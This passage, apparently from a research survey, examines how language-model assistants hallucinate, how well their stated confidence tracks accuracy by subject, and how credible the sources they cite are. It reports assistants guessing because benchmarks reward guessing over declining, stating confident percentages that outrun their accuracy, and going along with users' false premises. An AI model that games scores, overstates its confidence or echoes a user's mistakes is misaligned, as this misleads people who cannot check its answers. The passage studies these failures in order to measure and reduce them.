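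A name gives no clue to a birthday, so a model asked for a birthday it has never seen can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate can therefore be no lower than about 20%. The number of facts the model has seen once indicates how many others it has never seen. It may still answer some of the once-seen facts correctly, because it may have memorised them.

The proof subtracts small allowances for lucky guesses and for chance variation in the training data, and it has several conditions:

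- The facts must be arbitrary, like birthdays. A model can often work out the capital of a province or the plural of a rare noun from patterns in other text.
- The questions must come up in the same proportions as in the training text. People who ask about obscure subjects more often than the text does should expect more errors.
- The model must be a base model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant.
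- It must also be roughly calibrated, in the sense that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict ordinary text badly.

Because of the last two conditions, the floor doesn't apply directly to the assistants people use. Developers train them further, and can teach them to decline when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is avoidable, and blame its persistence largely on tests that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. On such tests, a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that declines to answer, so developers seeking high scores have a reason to reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state how confident a model must be before it answers, and that the penalty for errors match that threshold.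 AA-Omniscience's one-point penalty corresponds to 50% confidence, although its instructions don't give a figure.

The argument also predicts that more training text should raise accuracy, because it leaves fewer facts unseen. The hallucination rate should depend on later training, which affects how a model responds to questions about facts it still hasn't seen. This fits the large differences in hallucination rate between models of similar general ability, but doesn't prove that later training causes them.

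### Invented subjects and false premises

Tests of obscure facts are hard to build because somebody has to find the answers. Evaluators can avoid this by asking about things that don't exist. If an evaluator invents a beetle and asks what it eats, the model should reply that it doesn't know of such a beetle, and any diet it gives is wrong. *HalluLens* (Yejin Bang and colleagues, 2025) includes a test like this, with some of the names made by recombining the names of real things such as animals and medicines.

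Invented subjects resemble very obscure ones in that the model has read nothing about them. However, the results can make a model that declines too readily look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model declines 90% of questions about invented museums and 85% of questions about small real ones. It barely distinguishes between them, and a user who took its refusal as a sign that a museum didn't exist would often be wrong. The evaluator also has to be sure that the invented subject doesn't exist, and a search that finds nothing can't prove this.

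*MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of geographical questions in many languages, deals with the first problem by comparing how often models reject its false-premise questions with how often they refuse answerable questions built from the same templates. Without retrieval, the models refused these matched questions more often than answerable questions in general, by between 7.1 and 48.4 percentage points. A comparison with the general refusal rate would therefore have made the models seem much better at spotting false premises than they were.

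A low refusal rate can also mislead. When *MultiGlobeQA* gave models retrieval tools, several refused at most 4.1% of the matched answerable questions. But they used up their budget on at least 74% of those questions, so the low refusal rate doesn't show that they were answering them.

False premises are common in ordinary questions, because people misremember things. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in questions about real news stories. In one story, officials described the nine people killed in an avalanche, and the altered question asked who the six survivors were. The models could choose "Insufficient information to answer." All four models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions and much lower on the altered ones.

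| Model, with web search | Noticed the false premise | Correct final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Claude noticed most of the errors but still usually made the wrong choice. For someone reading the full reply, the wrong choice may matter less than it seems. One altered question, for example, credited a figure of 53% to the wrong organisation. A model that pointed out the mistake and then chose 53% would have told the reader everything she needed, but the test would have counted its choice as wrong. The first column is therefore probably more relevant to someone who can't check. In that column, GPT-5 failed to warn its user about 64% of the false premises.

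These results show that an assistant can be right about 90% of the time on properly worded questions and still repeat a user's mistake back to her. A user who can't check the answer usually can't check her premise either. The researchers tested each model on 100 English questions that they wrote to mislead, so the results don't measure how often false premises cause errors in everyday use. Newer versions of all four models also exist.

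### Questions that never enter a test

A test can include only questions with established answers, which excludes many questions that people ask assistants. SimpleQA dropped questions on which its two writers disagreed. AA-Omniscience, by Jackson and colleagues, takes its questions from authoritative sources, mostly in English, and removes any without a single clear answer. For example, it removed a question about how much copper a mine would produce at a certain price because the question was too ambiguous.

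Tests with answer keys include only questions whose answers an evaluator could find, and the developers' training data may well have contained those answers. This should make assistants look more reliable than they are on uncheckable questions. But the same tests discard questions that most models get right, which makes assistants look less reliable. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so Fable 5.2's 79% on AA-Omniscience could overstate or understate how often it is right about things that no one can look up.

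The ranking of models seems to change less than their scores when the questions change. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points, but the order of the models stayed the same. The order was also broadly similar on questions with false premises. Grok 4 was still first and GPT-5 still last, although the gap between them grew from 8 points to 51. A user might reasonably expect the assistant that does better on a test to do better on her question too, without expecting either assistant to be as accurate as its score.

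Evaluators can reduce the problem by using facts that a model couldn't have learned. In the news study, chatbots with web search switched off answered questions about events that happened after their training ended. They were right 51% to 61% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. So a model can often guess correctly about something it has never read, at least when it has options to choose from.

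A more direct approach is to choose some uncheckable claims at random and spend far more effort on them than an ordinary audit would, for example by visiting archives or writing to the museum. Suppose an audit leaves 300 claims unsettled, and researchers pick 50 of them at random. They settle 40 and find that 32 of those are true. Between 64% and 84% of the 50 are then true, depending on the ten that remain. Because the researchers picked the 50 at random, that range is also a fair estimate for the other 250, apart from sampling error.

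## Whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy subject by subject

A test score is an average over a set of answers, so a score of 79% on professional questions doesn't help anyone find the 21% that are wrong. A confidence score can differ from one answer to the next, so in principle it could help. How well it works depends on where the score comes from, and often on the subject of the question.

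### Five ways to score an answer

The confidence score that takes the least computation uses probabilities the model already produces. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Long answers get low scores just because they are long, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.71 here.

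Either figure measures how likely the model was to produce those words, rather than how likely the claim is to be true. "1986" and "It opened in 1986" make the same claim but can have very different probabilities. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested the product on GPT-4.1's answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

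The P(True) method shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. The score is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false", so 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.75. This method did much better on the same questions, at 71%. Its weakness is that the model is checking its own answer, so whatever led it to a wrong date may also lead it to approve that date.

The easiest way for an ordinary user to gauge a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage, but the replies tend to cluster. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models in one test were multiples of five. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found that two models mostly reported values such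 as 85%, 90% and 95%. If nearly every answer gets one of a few high percentages, they can't do much to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Researchers can also ask one model the same question repeatedly and see how often its answers agree. A model that has learned a date well should keep giving it, while one that is guessing should give several. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023:

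1. Ask the question several times, with some randomness in the choice of each token.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1986" and "It opened in 1986" count as one.
3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, p.
4. Add up −p ln p over all the groups.

Suppose six of ten answers about the Bob Marley museum give 1986, three give 1987 and one gives 1985. Their semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

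Disagreement among a model's answers is a poor sign of error when a question has several right answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of naming an over-the-counter drug for a headache. If a model gives acetaminophen six times, ibuprofen twelve times and a wrong answer twice, 90% of its answers are right, but acetaminophen gets an agreement score of only 30%. They tested for this effect on 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of a large Llama model rose from 48% to 62%, while its average agreement score fell from 51% to 36%. Subjects differ in how many of their questions have several right answers, so agreement scores could be low across a whole subject even when the model answers it accurately.

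Finally, researchers can examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. A small classifier, called a probe, can learn to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right, if someone supplies examples that are already marked. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared probes with the confidence percentages stated by five open models. The probes cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 17 percentage points on factual questions and 18 on logic, but by only 6 on mathematics. This method requires access to the model's internals, which users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

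### Mistakes that a model repeats

The hardest mistakes to catch are the ones a model makes every time, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls self-consistent errors. The test for them starts with a wrong answer the model gave with randomness turned off, then collects 15 more answers with randomness turned on. If all 16 mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent.

Semantic entropy can't detect self-consistent errors, even in principle. A wrong answer that never varies has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible, so no right answer can look more certain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting inconsistent errors and 0.46 at detecting self-consistent ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger models made self-consistent errors at least as often as smaller ones.

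On difficult material, high agreement among a model's repeated answers can therefore be weak evidence that they are correct. The same paper cites Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on a set of graduate-level science questions even when more than 80% of its repeated answers agreed. In the paper's own experiments, letting a model reason before answering made its errors more consistent, although developers mostly add reasoning to make models more accurate.

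False source material can make a model confidently wrong, just as faulty recall can. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) took 3,000 questions that came with supporting passages and had another model rewrite the passages to include plausible falsehoods. Three open models then answered each question 15 times. Given the false passages, the models answered most questions wrong nearly every time, and their token probabilities often showed little uncertainty.

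The other methods offer only partial protection. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has, almost by definition, assigned it a high probability. Probes seem more promising because they are trained on labeled mistakes, and Zhou and colleagues found that they detected unreliable answers better than direct measures of uncertainty did. But a probe can't use information the model never learned. If a model learned a false date the same way it learned thousands of true ones, its activations may look the same for both.

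### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bins according to confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

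Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. The Brier score uses each answer separately. If f_i is the confidence in answer i, and o_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (f_i − o_i)²

Lower is better for both. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. (The name stands for "area under the curve", after a graph from which one can also calculate it.)

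*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two hypothetical models to show how far these measures can diverge. Model A reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and it is right 80% of the time. The two models score as follows:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
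| Model A | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 80% | 0.16 | 0.074 | 1.0 |

Model A has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is useless for picking out its wrong answers. A reader who knows that "60%" from Model B means "wrong" will never be misled by it. Model B gets the better Brier score because the score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This also makes it hard to tell which of the two a good score reflects.

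Real models can have surprisingly bad Brier scores, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random on questions with four options and reports 25% confidence gets a score of 0.19. A model that is right 75% of the time but always reports 100% confidence gets 0.25. On *ConfidenceBench*, several of the 15 models tested did worse than such a guesser, despite reasonable accuracy.

The word "calibration" also causes some confusion. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) points out that researchers use it both for the match between confidence and accuracy and for the ability to rank answers. Kapikiran and colleagues call their AUC "Calibration-AUC", so when they report that calibration is stable, they mean that the ranking is stable.

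A score can be better calibrated in one language than in another and still be worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) scored matching sets of about 6,000 true and false statements in each of eight languages. Its method compares how probable a statement's wording is when the prompt describes it as factual and when the prompt describes it as false. The ECE was 0.16 in English and 0.06 in Hindi and Thai, which looks like better calibration in the languages for which models usually have less training text. However, the AUC was 0.78 in English, 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. If about half of the statements are true, a score that stays near 50% will be well calibrated without distinguishing true statements from false ones.

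### Calibrating within each subject

In the first section's example, an assistant gave 100 answers at 80% confidence and got 70 out of 80 right in geography and 10 out of 20 right in medicine. Its overall ECE was 0, but it was underconfident by 7.5 points in geography and overconfident by 30 points in medicine.

Fitting a separate correction for each subject would handle this example. But *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) points out that separate corrections assume the groups don't overlap, whereas a question about drug regulation belongs to both medicine and law. Multicalibration allows overlaps, and *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) introduced its use in scoring language models' answers.

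The definition starts with one group. For each confidence value v that occurs in the group, take the squared gap between v and the accuracy of the group's answers at that value. The group's error is the average of these squared gaps, weighted by how often each value occurs:

K(group) = Σ_v (share of the group's answers scored v) × (v − accuracy at v)²

The researcher chooses a tolerance, α. A score is multicalibrated if, for every group on the list, K is at most α divided by the group's share of all answers. In the example, K is 0.0056 for geography and 0.09 for medicine. If α is 0.001, the limits are 0.00125 for geography and 0.005 for medicine. K exceeds the limit in both subjects, so the score is not multicalibrated.

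A common fitting method repeatedly makes the correction that helps most. For each combination of group and confidence value, it multiplies the squared gap between confidence and accuracy by the share of all answers affected. This gives 0.0045 for geography and 0.018 for medicine, so the method first changes medicine's scores from 80% to the observed 50%. It then changes geography's scores to 87.5% and stops because both groups are within the limit. Each step lowers the Brier score by exactly the amount calculated, from 0.160 to 0.142 and then to 0.1375.

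The correction also raises the overall AUC from 0.5 to 0.69, because geography answers now have higher scores than medical answers and are more often right. Within medicine, though, every answer now has a score of 50%, so the AUC there is still 0.5. A patient can learn from the scores that half of the assistant's medical answers are wrong, but not which ones.

Small groups get less protection, because dividing by a small share loosens the limit. With the same α, a subject that makes up 1% of the answers passes with a K of 0.1, which allows a gap of about 32 points. Researchers can choose a stricter α, but they need more marked answers to tell a real gap from chance, and obscure subjects have the fewest.

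### Adding cues from the model's reasoning

In October 2026, Fedorova and colleagues extended this method by grouping answers by the reasoning the model wrote beforehand, as well as by topic. A second model read the reasoning for each answer and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained an expression of uncertainty, a revision of an earlier claim or an independent check of a step. Each question defined a group. The first section's computer-security example comes from this study.

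The researchers tested it on Qwen3-8B with four question sets. MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, MMLU-Pro is a harder version, TriviaQA is general trivia, and PopQA asks about people and things of varying fame. The table gives Brier scores on answers they hadn't used for fitting.

| Groups used in the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one correction for everything) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
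| Topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On three of the four sets, information about the model's reasoning helped more than the question's topic, and adding the topic to it made almost no difference. The exception is PopQA, the set most like the questions that users can't check. When a model is recalling an isolated fact, its reasoning may contain fewer clues, while how often it is right depends heavily on the kind of fact.

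Correcting scores using only the model's reasoning also improved calibration within topics on all four sets, even though the correction never used the topics. For answers with initial scores of 90–100% in each of the six MMLU subjects examined, which ranged from nutrition to applied ethics, a single overall correction left scores too high where the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low where it didn't. So part of the apparent difference between subjects may come from how often the model's reasoning expresses uncertainty.

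Fedorova and colleagues say their most significant limitation is that they need representative marked data. A predictor fitted to trivia may give poor results on politics. They suggest that another model could mark the answers if labels are missing, but warn that its judgments may not match people's. This is a serious obstacle for uncheckable claims, because a model that marks obscure answers may share the errors it is supposed to find.

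### Overconfidence on hard questions

Michael and colleagues measured how the gap between confidence and accuracy varies across kinds of question. They preregistered their study, committing to their analyses in advance. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered six sets of questions and gave a probability with each answer. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%.

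That nine-point gap is an overall figure, and the direction of the error varied by subject. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, where they got 59% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

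The question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. A model is told someone's sex and minimum age, and guesses the age at which that person will die. It then gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability. If S_i is the chance of surviving to age i, given the person's sex and minimum age, and q_i is the chance of dying at that age, a guess of k with a margin of r years is right with probability

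p = Σ S_i × q_i, summed from i = k − r to i = k + r

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. The real probability therefore rose by 82 points between the hardest and easiest versions, but confidence rose by only 46.

The five reasoning models did much better on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for the six chat models. This is encouraging because most current assistants reason before answering. However, the difficulty of a LifeEval question is obvious from its wording, since a margin of one year is narrower than one of 20. A question about a small museum's opening date doesn't show how little the training data contained about it, so lowering confidence by the right amount may be much harder for a model.

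If a model's confidence falls too little as questions get harder, we should expect it to be overconfident in subjects that are hard for it and underconfident in subjects that are easy. Two subjects that differ only in difficulty can then need opposite corrections.

A model's measured confidence also depends on how the evaluator asks for it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed six open models MMLU questions with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were in it. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence in the same answer was higher when it appeared as the model's own, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage, and 27 with a scale from "very low" to "very high".

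The effect varied a lot between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but under two points in Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so the effect also applied to wrong answers. Putting the answer in the user's message reduced the ECE. Users can easily try something similar by pasting an answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right. But if the change lowered every score by the same amount, it would not change the ranking of right and wrong answers.

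Much of this overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each model before and after that training, using token probabilities to measure confidence. On average, the training and the chat format together raised the ECE by about 16 points, even though accuracy improved.

### Whether ranking gets worse on specialised subjects

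Cacioli's study looked at discrimination instead. Four open models with seven to nine billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven levels of randomness, which produced 224,000 answers. The confidence score was the average log probability of the tokens in each answer. Cacioli measured what share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is removed by knowing its score. The share is 0 if the score carries no information about whether the answer is right and 1 if it removes all uncertainty. The table gives the results for TriviaQA.

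| Subject | Llama-3 Instruct | Mistral | Llama-3 Base | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

Confidence was least informative in science and technology for every model. This result uses corrected figures, because an automatic marker had rejected many right answers that came inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's. After the correction, the study no longer found that the most accurate models had the least informative confidence. The marker still makes mistakes, and a right answer marked wrong makes confidence look less informative than it is. If scientific terms are harder to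 match automatically than the names of singers, part of the gap between science and other subjects could come from the marking.

Kapikiran and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in September 2026. They gave five models three sets of questions, which they considered increasingly specialised: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; MMLU; and questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Accuracy fell steadily from the first set to the last, but the AUC didn't. They concluded that the reliability of a model's confidence depends little on how specialised the subject is.

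Some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different properties. Michael and colleagues found that overconfidence grows with difficulty, which is a finding about calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. A model can become more overconfident on medical questions and still give its right answers higher confidence scores than its wrong ones. Kapikiran and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so their result isn't evidence that 80% confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in medicine as in general knowledge.

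The choice of metric can't explain the conflict with Cacioli, because Cacioli also measured discrimination, using a measure that ranked the four models in the same order as the AUC did. The method of scoring confidence probably explains more. Kapikiran and colleagues tried nine methods and based their conclusion on the best one for each model and set of questions. Their results for individual methods are much less consistent.

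| Model and method | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, best method | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1, whole-answer probability | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Ministral 3B, best method | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Ministral 3B, one combined method | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

(The combined method has the model choose among its own answers, judge the chosen one, and say whether none of them is right.)

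An evaluator can find the best method for a subject only by marking answers in that subject. Someone who has to pick a method in advance should expect results to vary more from subject to subject.

The studies also apply both "stable" and "domain-specific" to variation of about the same size. In Cacioli's data, overall scores of 0.15 and 0.30 corresponded to AUCs of 0.76 and 0.85. Using that as a rough conversion, the Llama-3 Instruct results in the table range from an AUC of about 0.75 in science to 0.88 in sports. Ministral's best AUC in the other study ranges from 0.62 to 0.74, so both ranges are about 12 points wide.

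Discrimination therefore seems to vary between subjects, but it doesn't reliably get worse in more specialised ones. However, the specialised questions in these studies come from exams and trivia collections, and obscure subjects might give different results. Most of the models were also small. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) allows a broader comparison, with the stated confidence of 33 leading models on 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 in each of six subject groups. But a model that gets 90% right would have only 25 wrong answers in a group, so its AUC for that group would have a margin of error of around 0.1. Patterns that many models share would be more convincing than any one model's profile.

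### Carrying a correction to a new subject

If no one can mark answers in the subject that matters, the remaining option is to fit a correction to the model's confidence scores on another subject and hope that it carries over. Platt scaling, for example, replaces a score s with 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)), where a and b are chosen to fit the marked answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted corrections like this to each of three datasets and tried them on the other two. Corrections to scores based on semantic uncertainty carried over best. A borrowed correction sometimes beat one fitted to the target dataset, because the target's own errors gave too weak a signal to learn from.

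This worked only if the models' confidence erred in the same direction on both datasets, which the hard-easy effect makes difficult to satisfy. A correction that lowers confidence on law-school logic puzzles would also lower it on science trivia, where most models in the study by Michael and colleagues were already underconfident.

A more ambitious approach is to train the model itself to report better percentages. Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer each training question several times, and calculated how often answers with a given level of agreement were right. They then trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. The table shows the effect on three kinds of question that weren't included in training.

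| Test | AUC before | AUC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Ranking improved on all three, but calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. The gains were also much smaller than on the subjects used in training, where the ECE typically fell from around 0.6 to 0.05. The training targets may partly explain the TruthfulQA result, because they assign high confidence to answers that the model repeats, and it might well repeat a common misconception.

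Variety in the training helped, as models trained on only one of the three sets improved little or not at all at comparing their confidence on the other two, and sometimes got worse. Teaching the model to compare its confidence between pairs of questions, as well as to state percentages, raised the AUC on medicine to 0.79 and lowered the ECE to 0.15.

Other results suggest that calibration learned on a single subject can carry over to others. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a small model's confidence on mathematics alone and tested it on SimpleQA's obscure facts. The model got very few of them right, but its calibration improved significantly and rivalled that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Low accuracy makes good calibration easier, since a model that always reports 5% will do well if it is nearly always wrong.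 But the model was also competitive at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right, which constant low confidence couldn't have achieved. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) likewise found that a separate confidence predictor trained on mathematical reasoning stayed well calibrated on factual questions, where stated percentages and P(True) were overconfident.

In July 2026, Kale studied a predictor that uses a model's activations, before the model answers, to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. The predictor carried over well from two sets of factual questions to a third, but performed substantially worse when moved between domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found a similar limit for AI agents, where transfer was best between tasks that require similar kinds of thinking.

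Kale's test was harder in some ways, because the predictor had no answer to examine and learned from at most 500 examples. The direction of transfer may also matter, because mathematical reasoning offers many more chances to notice errors than factual recall does. Kale's "domains" are broader than school subjects, so moving from history to medicine would count as staying within factual recall, where transfer worked. Fedorova and colleagues similarly report that corrections using reasoning cues transferred well between their four datasets, which are mostly factual, although each correction did best on its own dataset.

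An evaluator can check a correction fitted on other subjects for large errors before using it on a new one. If the correction is accurate, then among 100 marked answers with a corrected score of 80%, the share that are right should be within about eight points of 80%. This check would usually reveal a 15-point error but not a five-point one. If nobody can mark even 100 answers, a correction trained on varied subjects is probably better than the model's raw percentage, but it can also make the percentage worse, as the TruthfulQA result shows.

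## Source reputation, source support and correctness in deployed assistants

Most people who use an assistant see links but no confidence score, so they can judge an answer by how credible its sources are or by whether those sources support it. Auditors have measured both in deployed assistants but have rarely checked whether either predicts a correct answer.

### How a website gets its rating

Researchers who study assistants' sources often use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which covers about 8,000 web domains. Experts produce such ratings by reading a site's articles and looking for misinformation, bias and propaganda, according to *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026). MBFC rates each site's factual reporting from low to very high and labels its political leaning separately.

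A publisher's rating, like an assistant's track record, covers many statements, but the reader wants to know about one. Reputable publishers still make mistakes. Wikipedia's article on the Bob Marley museum, for example, gave two founding years. Many statements from sources with poor reputations, such as Facebook, are also true. Cedella Marley's Facebook page is probably the best evidence of when she visited the museum.

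Many sites also have no rating, probably including most new sites and small museums' websites. Researchers may leave such sites out of their percentages. Suppose an assistant cites 100 pages, of which 64 are on credible sites and 20 are on unrated ones. Its credibility rate is 64 out of 80, or 80%, but the share of all its sources that deserve trust could be anywhere from 64% to 84%. Unverifiable claims cause the same problem in audits, and in both cases it is probably worst for obscure subjects.

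Ratings can also go out of date, because a site's standards may rise or fall. Eldifrawi and colleagues built a system that predicts a site's rating from its articles without knowing the site's name. It matched MBFC's factual ratings for 90% of sites, and for 95% when they gave recent articles more weight, so that articles from the latest year counted twice as much as those from the year before. Because the system learns from MBFC's ratings, it would also learn any mistakes in them.

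A quicker option is to ask a language model to rate a site. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an audit of nine models whose ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only about 0.50 with those of human experts. An evaluator who took the models' agreement as confirmation would be overlooking shared errors, the mistake described earlier.

### What four assistants cited

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, rated the sources that four assistants used in 600 conversations each. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 on each of five topics, and reworded them so that a search would be less likely to lead directly to the original article. They asked about each claim in six ways, three as a user who wanted to verify it and three as a user who already believed it.

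The table gives the average share of rated sources that were credible. The researchers used MBFC's ratings, and also counted government websites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed.

| Topic | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 82% | 77% | 92% | 90% |
| Climate change | 80% | 73% | 92% | 88% |
| US politics | 73% | 68% | 83% | 79% |
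| Russia–Ukraine war | 71% | 70% | 85% | 77% |
| Local issues | 69% | 69% | 79% | 66% |
| All topics | 75% | 71% | 86% | 80% |

Most of the remaining sources had middling ratings. Sources with low credibility made up 0.7% of the total for Perplexity and 2.3% for GPT-4o, which had the highest share of the four. They were most common on climate change and the war in Ukraine. On the war, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

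Even at a rate of 2%, 15% of GPT-5's conversations included at least one disinformation source, because it cited about 20 sources in each conversation. Perplexity cited about six sources at a time, and 3.5% of its conversations included a disinformation source. An assistant that lists more sources looks more thorough but has more chances to include a bad one.

The user's attitude made little difference to the credibility of the sources. GPT-5's credible share fell from 72.8% when the user wanted to verify the claim to 69.9% when the user believed it, and GPT-4o's low-credibility share rose from 1.8% to 2.7%. The margins of error overlap in both cases, and Perplexity's credible share was identical for both kinds of user, though Vykopal and colleagues treat the changes as a sign that framing affects which sources assistants find. A false premise had a much larger effect on answers in the news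 study by Suzgun and colleagues, so a mistaken user may get a worse answer from much the same sources.

In the 58 conversations where GPT-5 reasoned for longer before answering, 86% of its sources were credible, compared with 70% in the others. The system determined when to reason for longer, so those conversations may have differed in other ways.

### Support on local subjects

Vykopal and colleagues also measured support by having a Llama model compare each claim in an answer with passages from the pages the assistant had cited. If part of an answer had no link of its own, they compared it with every page cited in the conversation. This was lenient, since a reader wouldn't know which page to open.

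Overall, cited pages supported between 74% of claims for Qwen Chat and 86% for Perplexity. The researchers then repeated the comparison using only the credible pages. The contrast between health and local issues is the most useful one for obscure subjects.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: any cited page supports the claim | 85% | 86% | 89% | 77% |
| Local: any cited page supports the claim | 75% | 83% | 81% | 70% |
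| Health: a credible page supports the claim | 84% | 82% | 87% | 81% |
| Local: a credible page supports the claim | 66% | 64% | 67% | 53% |

(Qwen Chat's 81% can't be part of its 77%, so the two measures must have been calculated on slightly different bases, and small gaps between them mean little.)

The share of GPT-5's claims supported by any page was about four percentage points lower on local issues than on health, but the share supported by credible pages was 18 points lower. Pages known to be unreliable explain little of this, since they supported only 3% of its local claims. The rest of the support came from pages with a middling rating or none, some of which may be excellent local newspapers that MBFC has never reviewed. The lower figure for credible support therefore partly reflects how well MBFC covers local sites, and doesn't show that GPT-5's answers were less accurate on local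 issues.

The study can't settle that question because it doesn't report how often the assistants reached the right verdict on the 100 claims. The claims were also unusual because professionals had already investigated all of them. About 89% of conversations with the two OpenAI models cited at least one fact-checking site. Someone asking about a rumour that no fact-checker has examined can't expect sources this good.

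### Well-known publishers and bare pages

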